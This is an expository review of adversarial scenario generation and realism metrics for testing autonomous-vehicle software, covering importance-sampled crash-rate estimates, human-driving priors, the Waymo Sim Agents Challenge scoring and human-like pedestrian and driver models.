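Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs over stretches of 400 metres, changing only 1.7% of the nearby vehicles' moves for the first program and 1.5% for the second. They needed 87,400 tests to bring the margin of error for the first program down to 30% of its estimated crash rate. Natural traffic would have required 43.9 million tests, about 500 times as many. For the second program, it would have required about 6,000 times as many. The second program crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, but after weighting, its estimated rate was one crash in 1.54 million miles. The rates for five types of crash also matched natural simulation within the margin of error.

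### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues calculated the adversary's choices from a formula. A neural network could learn them instead, but it would have trouble learning from the few informative moments among the many uneventful ones. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) delete the uneventful steps from the training data and join the critical ones as if they were consecutive. This removed 99.78% of the steps in their two-lane highway simulation.

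They also replaced the usual reward for causing a crash. Their adversary loses reward whenever a crash has a large weight, which means the simulator produced it too rarely relative to its probability in real traffic. The adversary does best by causing the most likely crashes often, which makes the estimated crash rate more precise.

On the two-lane highway, about one test in 310 ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. The weighted estimate agreed with the estimate from natural traffic, and reaching the 30% margin took about 2,100 times fewer tests. Feng, Sun and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and they estimate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

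The same paper includes a run without the weights, in which the adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received 20 points for any crash. In one episode, a vehicle cut in ahead of the tested car, a second changed lanes towards it and a third accelerated from behind, so that the three "cooperatively encircled" it. Each move came from a list of 33 ordinary ones. The coordination makes the episode suspicious, and only the probability of the moves taken together can reflect that.

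### Imitating people first and attacking afterwards

A developer who only wants to find faults doesn't need a crash rate, and can use the prior as part of the adversary's reward. Hao, Cui and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, in three stages:

1. They calibrate two standard driver models to recordings, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. These models drive the surrounding traffic.
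2. They train a policy to imitate the recorded drivers while a second network learns to tell its driving from theirs. The imitating policy becomes the human-driving prior.
3. They train the adversary by reinforcement learning. It earns reward for approaching and hitting the tested car, and a smaller reward for naturalness.

They measure naturalness by comparing the adversary's choices with the prior's at each step. Each policy gives a bell curve over possible accelerations and steering angles, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two curves are, with zero meaning they are identical. The naturalness score is (25 − KL) / 25, limited to between 0 and 1.

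On recordings from a Californian highway, the adversary averaged 0.81 for naturalness, while one trained only to attack averaged 0.25. The more natural adversary hit the tested car in 42% of simulations, compared with 63% for the attack-only adversary. Hao and colleagues report a 44% gain on an average of naturalness and adversarial strength. At a junction, where the attack-only adversary already scored 0.56 for naturalness, the gain was only 1%.

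These naturalness scores have the same weakness as Wachi's, because they measure what the adversary was trained for and the baseline wasn't. Averaging over steps can also hide brief unnatural behavior. An adversary could copy the prior exactly for 95 steps out of 100 and swerve into the tested car in the other five. Since no step can score below zero, its average would still be at least 0.95, higher than the published result.

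Hao and colleagues also checked quantities that the reward didn't measure directly, including acceleration. In ordinary simulated driving, accelerations ranged from −3.1 to 2.1 metres per second squared. The pure attacker's ranged from −6.7 to 10.6, and their own adversary's from −4.9 to 6.3. That is a clear improvement, but the adversary's maximum is still three times the ordinary one. It is also more than twice the limit of 3 metres per second squared that they set for the human demonstrations, so the prior had no examples of accelerations that high to learn from.

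They also sorted the collisions into ten types and labelled three as counter-intuitive, including T-shaped and rear-to-rear collisions. None of their own adversary's collisions were of those three types. That suggests realism on a highway, but T-shaped collisions are a familiar kind of real accident at junctions, so avoiding them altogether there isn't a sign of realism.

### What a product of probabilities hides

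Suppose one adversary makes a single move with a probability of one in a million, such as a full-lock swerve on an empty road. Another makes six moves in a row with a probability of 0.1 each, perhaps braking a little late and then drifting slightly towards the next lane. Both sequences have a probability of one in a million, but anyone watching would find the swerve bizarre and might not notice anything odd about the second driver.

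Developers could catch the swerve by also setting a minimum probability for each step. But real crashes often begin with one gross mistake, and a strict minimum would exclude those crashes too.

Length distorts the score even more. If a driver chooses between two equally ordinary actions every second, any particular 20-second sequence has a probability of about one in a million, the same score as the swerve. Scores are therefore only comparable between sequences of the same length, or after testers divide by the number of steps. They also depend on how finely the prior splits up the actions, since halving the width of each acceleration band roughly halves the probability of each choice. This can change which sequences pass a fixed naturalness threshold, but it doesn't affect importance sampling, because the same factor appears in p and q and cancels out.

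Maximising the product can also select behaviour that people rarely show. If people hold a steady speed in 90% of seconds, the most probable 100-second sequence has no change of speed, but a driver would produce it only about once in 38,000 tries. A search for the most probable failure therefore tends to favour road users who are unusually steady until the crash. The pedestrian who walked straight into the car's path without changing pace may be an example.

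The product is also only as good as its assumptions about which choices are independent. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, and Feng, Yan and colleagues assume that vehicles choose independently of one another at each step. But inattention persists from one second to the next. If a driver has a 10% chance of failing to react in any given second and the seconds are independent, the chance of three such seconds in a row is 0.1%. If a driver who misses one second instead has an 80% chance of missing the next, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%. A prior that ignores this persistence therefore underestimates the probability of the drowsy driver's lapse by a factor of 64. Researchers can fix this by including the driver's recent behaviour in the situation s, but they then need more data for each situation.

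### Where the recordings run out

The prior has the least data on rare human behaviour, which is where adversaries operate. Feng, Yan and colleagues had 186 million data points, but these contained only 14,000 lane changes, all in daylight on dry highways. If people make a certain reckless cut-in once in 100,000 lane changes, the recordings would most likely not contain one. The prior would give it a probability of zero, which Feng and colleagues treat as impossible, so the adversary would never try it. If the recordings did happen to contain one, the prior would put its probability at one in 14,000, about seven times too high.

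Such an error directly changes the estimated crash rate. In the worked example, if the true natural probability were one in 100,000 instead of the assumed one in a million, the true crash rate would be ten times the estimate, and no number of simulations would reveal it. Errors in the estimated chance of a crash are much less harmful. They slow the test, but the estimate remains correct on average because the adversary still makes some natural choices. The reported margin of 30% covers only the randomness of the simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues say that "unbiasedness" means agreement with their simulated natural traffic, so it doesn't correct for faults in that traffic.

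Some of the gaps come from design choices. In the 2021 study, no simulated driver brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, so the traffic contains no emergency stops, in which braking on a dry road can be about twice as hard. Each lane change takes one second. If the vehicle really crosses 3.5 metres in that time, it needs a sideways acceleration of at least 14 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The prior gives the decision to change lanes a realistic probability without describing a realistic path.

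Smooth curves avoid the zeros that come from counting, but their shape determines how likely extreme behaviour is. For a bell curve, the chance of being more than five standard deviations from the average is about 6 in 10 million. For a double-exponential curve with the same average and standard deviation, it is about 8.5 in 10,000, nearly 1,500 times higher. Ordinary driving data contain few observations that far out, so they may not be enough to determine which curve is right.

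Feng, Yan and colleagues compared speeds and gaps in their simulated traffic with the recordings over about 20,000 kilometres and found a close match. But they also cite a rate of one crash per 479,000 miles for human drivers on American highways. At that rate, 20,000 kilometres would contain about a fortieth of a crash on average, so we can learn almost nothing about dangerous behaviour from this check. A better check would compare the rate of crashes and near-crashes among the simulated human drivers with the rate among real ones.

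*Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) presents a method in which a single number, the confrontation factor, sets how aggressively the adversary interferes. Testers can use it to make a test gradually harder, but to interpret the result, they would still have to know how often real drivers interfere that much.

### Rare situations and ordinary reactions

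Even a perfectly calibrated prior can give a low probability to behaviour that nobody would call unnatural, such as the swerve around the fallen ladder. This happens when the prior's description of the situation contains only the positions and speeds of vehicles, which leaves out the reason for the swerve. If the description also includes the ladder, the swerve gets a high probability.

It helps to separate the probability that a situation arises from the probability that a person acts in a certain way once it has, because only the second describes the driver.

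Conflicts on the road are the most important case. Suppose that a conflict, such as two cars heading for the same gap, is under way in one of every 10,000 seconds of driving, and that drivers swerve hard in 1% of those seconds and at no other time. A hard swerve then has a probability of one in a million per second over all driving, but one in a hundred during a conflict, where it is a fairly ordinary reaction. To count as natural, an adversary judged against all driving would have to avoid swerving hard even in conflicts where human drivers sometimes do.

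Conditioning on a conflict is the best answer to the objection that probability confuses rare behavior with unnatural behavior, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to decide when a conflict begins, and there is even less data to use, because only a small part of any recording shows people in one. An adversary can also exploit this method by starting the conflict itself. It could cut across two lanes for no reason and then react to what follows just as a frightened person would, so that every action after the first would look natural. Testers who condition on a conflict therefore also need to ask how likely a person was to start it.

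## Naturalness as resemblance to recorded traffic

A human-driving prior scores a single trajectory. Researchers can instead simulate many drives and compare their overall statistics, such as speeds and gaps, with those of recorded traffic. They call a close match distributional realism. Under this definition, naturalness is a property of the simulated traffic as a whole, and only indirectly of any one driver.

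The difference matters when people behave in more than one way. Suppose that 70% of recorded drivers stop when a traffic light turns amber at a certain distance, and 30% drive on. If every simulated driver stops, each has made the more probable choice, so a prior would give them all high scores. But the simulation would never produce a driver who goes through on amber while the tested car is turning across the junction. Comparing the simulated drivers as a group with the recorded ones reveals the omission. This comparison also allows bizarre behaviour, provided it is as rare in the simulation as on the road.

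Comparing simulated and recorded traffic as populations doesn't show whether a single episode is natural. Even if the simulated traffic closely matches the recordings overall, the crash a developer wants to investigate may involve one of the few road users that behave unnaturally.

### Measuring the distance between two populations

To compare how hard drivers brake, researchers can sort decelerations into bands and work out the share in each. These are invented figures for recorded drivers and two simulators:

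| Deceleration | Recorded | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 m/s² | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 m/s² | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 8 m/s² | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from recorded | – | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wasserstein distance from recorded | – | 0.4 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. For simulator A, the average is 80%, 10% and 10% in the first three bands. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from this average is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the bands, where P is the distribution's share and M is the average share. The 80% band adds nothing because the shares are equal. For each distribution, the band with its other 20% adds 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or 0.2. The distance is the square root of the mean of the two divergences, √0.2, or about 0.45. It runs from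 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Simulator B gets the same result because the calculation ignores how far apart the bands are.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total shift that would turn one distribution into the other, with each share moved multiplied by how far it moves. Simulator A needs 20% of its braking moved by 2 metres per second squared, which gives 0.4. Simulator B needs the same share moved twice as far, which gives 0.8. Its emergency stops therefore count as the larger error, which seems right for braking.

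Neither distance is sensitive to rare events. If recorded drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared once in every 1,000 times and at 2 otherwise, a simulator that always brakes at 2 has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.006 and a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.02. It would pass as a near-perfect match on both measures despite having no emergency stops.

Comparing one quantity at a time also misses unrealistic combinations. Suppose half of the recorded drivers travel at 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap and the other half at 10 metres per second with a 15-metre gap. A simulator could swap the gaps, so that the fast drivers follow half a second behind the car ahead. Its distributions of speeds and gaps would still match the recordings exactly, with a statistical distance of zero for each.

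Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe one simulator that its developers evaluated with Jensen–Shannon distances on path curvature, and another whose developers used Wasserstein distances on speed and jerk. In the paper's own experiments, such dataset-wide comparisons were not very sensitive, so Montali and colleagues designed a score that is computed scene by scene.

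### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores a simulator

The Sim Agents Challenge is a public contest among traffic simulators, and its score has become a standard measure of realism. A real scene happens only once, so nobody can record 32 sets of drivers facing the same moment. The challenge instead compares many simulated futures with the single future that a Waymo car recorded:

1. The entrant receives a map and about one second of recorded movement for every road user in the scene. Starting from there, the simulator produces the next eight seconds 32 times. These runs, called rollouts, advance in steps of a tenth of a second, and the simulated road users must respond to one another.
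2. Waymo's scoring program computes a set of features for each road user. The 2023 version had nine: speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, distance to the road edge, and whether the road user collided or left the road.
3. For each feature, the program sorts the simulated values into bins to form a histogram. For speed, 32 rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 values, which the program pools regardless of when they occurred.
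4. At each step of the recording, the program looks up the share of simulated values in the bin that contains the real value. It combines these shares into a geometric mean, which is the likelihood of the recorded trajectory for that feature.
5. The score is a weighted sum of the likelihoods for all the features, averaged over scenes.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

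score = Σ w_d × (P_d,1 × P_d,2 × … × P_d,n)^(1/n)

where w_d is the weight of feature d, and P_d,1 to P_d,n are the shares from step 4 for every road user and time step. They use 20 bins.

Even an exact copy of the recording scores below 1. If a car spends four seconds in one speed bin and four in another, half of the speed values from 32 copies of its trajectory fall in each bin, so the likelihood for speed is 0.5. In the 2023 results, copied recordings scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645, and road users that kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287.

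The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge gives higher scores to simulators that capture the variety of human driving. Montali and colleagues tested a motion-prediction model that updated its plan at every step. It scored 0.421 when its 32 rollouts varied, but 0.338 when all 32 repeated its most probable prediction.

The score also avoids a problem with measuring how far each simulated car strays from its recorded path. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation, swinging abruptly back to the real driver's path may not be its most realistic next move.

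### The current version and the 2026 results

The current leaderboard uses the 2025 version of the metrics. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, that version adds a check for running red lights, bringing the total to ten features, and computes time to collision only for vehicles. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* presents the simulator SMART-R1 and reports that it scored 0.7858, ranking first on the leaderboard at the time of submission. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.7630 for SMART, an imitation-learning simulator, and 0.7647 for CAT-K, a refined version of the same kind of model.

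Small differences like these are hard to interpret. In *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, a report on a research workshop, Cornelisse (2025) concludes that it is hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies that learned to drive by practising against copies of themselves scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 when the training also kept them close to human driving. A small version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755 even though it collided more and completed fewer trips.

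Developers have also begun to train simulators on the score itself. Ahmadi and colleagues calculate the score with and without each rollout, reward the simulator for rollouts that raise it, and report state-of-the-art realism. SMART-R1 also describes its training as "metric-oriented". As with Wachi's adversaries, a high score after such training is weaker evidence about anything the score doesn't cover.

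### What happens when a simulator never crashes

Cornelisse tests the score more directly in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. She removed every scene with a collision or an off-road event, so that copying the recordings should be ideal. On the remaining scenes, 32 copies of the recorded trajectories scored 0.820, while a policy that moved at random scored 0.454. The score's usable range is therefore about 0.37, less than half of its apparent range.

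Collisions and off-road events each carry 25% of the weight in the version she analysed. When she marked one collision in every rollout of the perfect copies, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Marking a collision at every time step of a single rollout hardly changed the score. The program only checks whether a road user collides at least once in a rollout, so a brief scrape counts as much as eight seconds of continuous contact.

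This weighting would do less harm if the recordings were accurate. In 5,000 random scenes from the training data, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% contained an off-road event. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the data represent ordinary driving.

A rough calculation supports her. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of one crash per 479,000 miles for American highways. At that rate, a car that covers 135 metres in a nine-second clip would crash in about one clip in 5.7 million. City streets are more dangerous, but not by enough to bring the rate near one clip in 24. The off-road flags are less certain because people do drive over kerbs and verges, but 16.3% would still be a lot.

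In a separate test on 5,000 sampled scenes, Cornelisse compared two hypothetical policies. One reproduced the recordings exactly, including the flags for collisions and off-road events, and the other followed the same paths with those flags all set to zero. This second, "superhuman" policy scored 0.72, well below the first, and would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

The 0.72 isn't directly comparable with the 0.820, which came from cleaned scenes. If the score averages over road users, removing the flags can change it by at most 0.25 × 4.2% plus 0.25 × 16.3%, or about 0.05. The rest of the gap would then come from the choice of scenes. With a geometric mean across everyone in a scene, the flags would have a larger effect, because one road user with a likelihood close to zero would lower the whole group's score.

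Pooling time steps causes further problems. If a labelling error puts a collision early in a recording, a simulated car that collides at every step scores better than one that never collides. A car that accelerates hard at the start of a clip can also get the same acceleration score as one that accelerates hard at the end, even if only one of them had a clear road.

### The designers' aim

"The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge" treats simulation as "a distribution matching problem", in which a simulator is realistic if its scenarios occur as often as they do in the real world. The challenge therefore doesn't aim to identify the best driver. Montali and colleagues note that real traffic includes distracted drivers, close calls and collisions. A simulator that removes them all leaves out rare events that belong in the distribution. They also warn that deleting collisions after a simulation can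 remove those that the tested car caused, which makes its software look safer than it is.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a flawless policy should get a high score. If no simulated driver ever made a mistake, the tested car would never have to deal with one. But the answer only justifies reproducing collisions that really happened, not those that appear in the data because a labelling program drew two boxes slightly too large.

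Cornelisse acknowledges the designers' aim but argues that engineers also need to be able to control simulated drivers and work out why a test went wrong. She proposes treating collisions and off-road events as firm limits in ordinary driving and measuring human-likeness separately. That would make the score easier to interpret, but it would not show whether a simulator's crashes resemble real ones.

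A simulator can learn the wrong behavior from recordings even when every label is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't see. The recording shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a model that imitates it may learn to stop on an empty road. When they filtered out bad moves with hand-written rules, CAT-K's collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but so did its realism score, from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

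### Nominal driving as the wrong reference for an adversary

Judging adversaries by their resemblance to recorded traffic has a more basic problem than labelling errors, which can be corrected. Nearly all recorded driving is nominal, meaning ordinary driving without conflicts. Developers train an adversary to create conflicts, so the better it does this, the less its driving resembles the recordings. A large distance from nominal driving may mean that the adversary behaves like no human driver, or just that it creates conflicts as intended.

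Cornelisse's experiment with added collisions suggests how large the penalty is. Its trajectories matched the recordings in everything but the collision flags, yet they scored 0.57, only about 0.12 above random movement. An adversary that drove exactly as a real person does before a crash would lose about as much on its own collision score as one that rammed the tested car.

Ramming may even score as more natural than drowsy driving on the other features. Suppose the real driver kept the same distance from the road edge throughout an eight-second clip. A simulated drowsy driver who drifts out of position for the last four seconds would have half of the values in the right bin, for a likelihood of 0.5. An adversary that copies the real driver for seven seconds and then swerves into the tested car would score 7/8, or about 0.88, because it deviates for less time.

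Nominal recordings are still the right reference for background vehicles, which are supposed to drive normally. They can also help testers judge what an adversary does before a conflict begins, such as how fast it approaches and which lane it uses. A tester who wants a crash rate can weight each adversarial episode by importance sampling, so that the weighted population resembles ordinary traffic again. None of this shows whether the adversary behaved like a person once the conflict had begun.

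### Comparing conflicts with recorded conflicts

Answering that requires comparing simulated conflicts with real ones. Stoler and colleagues apply this principle when they decline to penalize adversaries for leaving the road, because drivers in real crashes often leave it. The most thorough use of the principle in simulating everyday traffic is NeuralNDE, which Yan, Zou and colleagues built from data on a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and describe in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023).

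Yan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the movements of all vehicles in a roundabout, using tracks that roadside sensors recorded 2.5 times a second. The network reproduced ordinary driving well, but its simulated vehicles crashed far too often because almost none of the training data came from dangerous situations. This is direct evidence that a simulator can match ordinary traffic and still get conflicts wrong.

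The researchers corrected the crashes in two steps. When the predicted movements would lead to a conflict, a component called the conflict critic accepts them with a probability that depends on the vehicles' trajectories. If it rejects them, a second network adjusts the movements to avoid the collision. The researchers set the probabilities so that the simulation would match real crash statistics.

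In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues also compared four other properties of its conflicts with real data:

- the mix of crash types, such as rear-end and sideswipe collisions
- the severity of the crashes, based on how abruptly each vehicle's speed changed on impact
- the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart
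- the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a small patch of road and another entering it

The real crash types and severities came from police reports for 2016 to 2020. Agreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, was close on all four. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and, like the Jensen–Shannon distance, ignores how far apart the bands are. In the braking example it would also be 0.45 for both simulators.

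The matches in crash rate and crash types are less impressive because Yan and colleagues tuned the conflict critic to produce them. The results for close distances and post-encroachment times are more informative because they don't list these among the statistics they tuned for. If the simulated vehicles had avoided each other too well or had crashed without any near-misses, that should have shown up in these figures.

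All of these data come from one roundabout, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Its rate is equivalent to about one crash every 5,100 miles, roughly 90 times the highway rate that Feng and colleagues cite. Conflicts recorded there would be a poor reference for judging a motorway cut-in.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a way to cover more kinds of road. Its simulated drivers follow standard models for keeping their distance and changing lanes. These models assume crash-free driving, so the researchers added random human errors and fitted the error probabilities to Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated crashes then matched the records in rate, type and location. But crash records mostly describe outcomes, and two simulators could produce the same number of sideswipes from different steering.

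NeuralNDE simulates everyday traffic, in which crashes are rare, whereas an adversary concentrates on whatever makes the tested car fail. If the tested car has a weakness in rear-end situations, a good adversary may cause only rear-end crashes. Comparing its crash types with those at a real roundabout would make the adversary look unnatural just because it had found that weakness. It is fairer to compare conflicts of the same kind, for example by checking whether the adversary's cut-ins have the same gaps, speeds and reactions as cut-ins that led to real crashes and near-crashes.

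### Crash and near-crash recordings

The detailed data for such a comparison come mainly from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles, and *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) reports that it contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. A larger American study, SHRP 2, recorded more than 3,500 drivers over about 34 million miles, and *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) counts about 7,000 verified near-crashes in it. Researchers have since reconstructed overhead views of the vehicles' movements in both studies, and *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) uses these reconstructions to estimate how dangerous a situation is.

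These numbers are large enough for studying near-crashes but small for studying crashes. If one type makes up 10% of all crashes, its share in a sample of 68 would typically fall between 3% and 17%. In a sample of 7,000 near-crashes, the share of a type that makes up 10% would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

Near-crashes are also a biased sample, because they probably leave out conflicts in which nobody reacted. The 100-Car study defines a near-crash as a conflict that requires a quick, severe manoeuvre to prevent a crash. If a drowsy driver drifts across the centre line, misses an oncoming car by half a metre and drifts back without either driver noticing, the episode probably wouldn't count. A reference set made up mainly of near-crashes would therefore overstate how often people react to danger, and an adversary that failed to react would look less natural than it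 should.

The search for events may add to this bias. In SHRP 2, a computer first flagged possible crashes and near-crashes in the data, and experts then checked the video. The experts could reject flagged events but not add new ones, so any close call that left no unusual trace in the data would be missing. The study also includes randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, which researchers can compare with conflicts to see what distinguishes them.

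The recordings also cover the volunteer's behaviour in more detail than the other driver's, because the cameras and sensors in the volunteer's car capture the other vehicle only while it is in view. An adversary usually plays the other vehicle, for which there is less data. The reconstructions of 100-Car conflicts can begin as little as 4.5 seconds before impact, which may be too late to show how the conflict started.

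Police reports cover every kind of driver and road, but they leave out near-misses and many minor collisions, and seldom give positions and speeds second by second. Datasets such as Waymo's record the precise movements of everyone nearby but, as Montali and colleagues acknowledge, contain few examples of dangerous driving. Cornelisse reports that participants at the 2025 workshop thought researchers now model ordinary driving well but have made much less progress on rare, high-stakes conflicts, partly because the data are sparse and sensitive.

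The age of the data matters too. The 100-Car study came out in 2006, before most drivers had smartphones. In nearly all of these recordings, people are reacting to other people. Yan and colleagues caution that drivers may treat an automated car differently, for example by cutting in more often if they expect it to give way.

Even with better data, an adversary could pass as natural by drifting out of its lane with the same speed and timing as a drowsy driver, but only when the tested car is alongside. Each drift would match the recorded ones, because researchers selected those for having ended in a conflict. To catch the adversary, they would also have to count how often it drifts when nobody is next to it, since drowsy drivers drift on empty roads too.

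## Naturalness as behaviour a driver could have a reason for

Unlike a drowsy driver, the adversary drifts only when the tested car is alongside. This difference suggests another definition, in which an act is natural if some goal, belief and set of human limits would lead a person to do it.

This definition covers mistakes as well as sensible choices. A driver who swerves around a fallen ladder wants to avoid it. A driver who merges three metres ahead of the tested car wants to change lanes and wrongly believes the lane is clear. A drowsy driver has no reason to cross the centre line, but a human limit, the need for sleep, explains it. The definition accepts all three, even if they are rare or end in a crash.

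### Turning the definition into checks

Testers can only check whether a simulated car behaves as a person with motives would, because the car has no motives to inspect. One check is to remove the tested car and run the adversary again from the same starting point to see whether it is going anywhere. A driver heading for an exit would still take it, whereas an adversary that has learned only to attack may stop or wander. Wachi's personal reward gives the adversary a destination during training, and this check would show whether it still heads for one.

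Testers should also restrict the adversary to information that a driver could have. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator, Gigaflow, in which vehicles observe the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their accelerations or goals. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) gives each simulated driver a half-circle of vision with a radius of 80 metres, which other vehicles can obstruct. Wachi's adversaries, by contrast, knew the exact state of the simulation.

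An easy way to give the adversary a human reaction time is to delay its observations. With a one-second delay, an adversary moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres before it can respond to anything unexpected, and it can no longer copy the tested car's steering within a twentieth of a second. A fixed delay is crude, though, because people respond sooner to things they expect.

The adversary should also make the kinds of errors people make. Drivers look away, hurry and misjudge gaps, and these lapses affect everything they do for a while. Like a distracted driver, a distracted adversary should be late to notice a red light or a cyclist as well as the tested car.

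### Pedestrians who hesitate and misjudge

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control parameter optimisation* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) builds human limits into pedestrians at a zebra crossing. The pedestrians follow COMMOTIONS, a model that combines imperfect perception, decision-making and movement. Its developers had checked it against encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a simulator study. Each set of parameters represents one individual, who may cross on one occasion and wait on the next because of random variation.

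Wang and colleagues compared these pedestrians with the standard ones in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A standard pedestrian walks towards its destination and makes simple movements to avoid obstacles, without deciding whether it is safe to cross. The car approached at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared 2 metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. Either CARLA's rule-based controller or Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, drove the car. The researchers ran each combination of pedestrian, driving program and timing 20 times.

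About 10% of the COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed before the car when it was 6 seconds away, and nearly all did at 18 seconds. Earlier studies also found that real pedestrians cross more readily when the gap is longer. The standard pedestrians showed no clear trend. With CARLA's controller, they often went first even at 6 seconds, and the car braked sharply in over 80% of those runs. With COMMOTIONS pedestrians, the figure stayed below 20% at every timing.

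The standard pedestrians also had several collisions, while the COMMOTIONS pedestrians had none. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of realism than the COMMOTIONS pedestrians' response to the gap, because a model of an unrealistically careful pedestrian would have no collisions either.

Wang and colleagues sampled 100 individuals and searched for the most dangerous moment at which each could appear. They measured danger by post-encroachment time at the point where the two paths cross. For eight individuals, the search found encounters below the safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Even these individuals were unsafe only some of the time.

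The search controlled who crossed and when, but not how they moved, so it couldn't make a pedestrian run at the car. It also had limited power to create dangerous encounters. When Wang and colleagues later re-ran the 100 worst encounters, the closest still left 1.05 seconds between pedestrian and car.

They then tuned the distance at which CARLA's controller begins emergency braking, separately on three sets of encounters: the eight dangerous ones, eight random COMMOTIONS encounters, and eight with a rule-based adversarial "jaywalker" that may dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. The table shows how each version performed in the 100 worst COMMOTIONS encounters.

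| Controller | Mean time between road users | Shortest time | Runs with sharp braking | Average delay to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour made the car too cautious. The extra delay was only a fifth of a second, but the car braked sharply more than twice as often as the version tuned on dangerous COMMOTIONS encounters.

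However, the comparison favours that version. Every test used COMMOTIONS pedestrians, and the 100 encounters included the eight used for tuning. Real people also sometimes freeze in the road or turn back, and a car that has never met such a pedestrian may be underprepared. A test with recorded pedestrians or a different pedestrian model would be fairer.

### Drivers who misperceive the road

*Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes HDSim, which gives simulated drivers human limits. Every driver uses the same competent driving policy, but a large language model writes code that changes what the policy perceives. An aggressive driver sees cars ahead as further away than they are, and a drunk driver sees straight lane markings as curved. The policy then responds sensibly to these false perceptions. After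 a crash, engineers can compare what the simulated driver perceived with what was there.

Li and colleagues combine three kinds of influence on their simulated drivers. Personality, such as aggression or caution, lasts for the whole drive. The language model periodically updates physical states such as fatigue or drunkenness, while distraction comes and goes at random. None of the drivers receives a reward for making the tested car fail.

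The researchers put 30 of these vehicles on CARLA's roads with InterFuser, a driving program that scored 100 in ordinary simulated traffic. Its score fell by 54.5% among aggressive drivers, 52.3% among drunk drivers, 38.1% among fatigued drivers and 35.4% among distracted drivers. Even cautious drivers lowered it by 21.9%. The effects of the traits weren't additive, since drivers who were both cautious and drunk lowered the score by only 14.7%, less than either trait alone.

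Li and colleagues say that HDSim reveals up to 68% more failures, but their results are driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The closest figure is a 67.6% fall in the score of another program, AIM, among aggressive drivers, and a fall in score can't be converted into a number of failures. The experiments are good evidence that varied drivers are harder to cope with, but they don't show how many new faults a developer would find.

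The evidence for realism is uneven across driving styles. Five people sorted 3,901 real trajectories by style, and Li and colleagues trained classifiers on these labels to recognise the styles in simulated driving. The classifiers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was about 98% for aggressive and cautious drivers, but 72.7% for fatigued drivers and 45.0% for distracted ones. This check didn't include drunk drivers, although they caused some of the largest falls in InterFuser's score.

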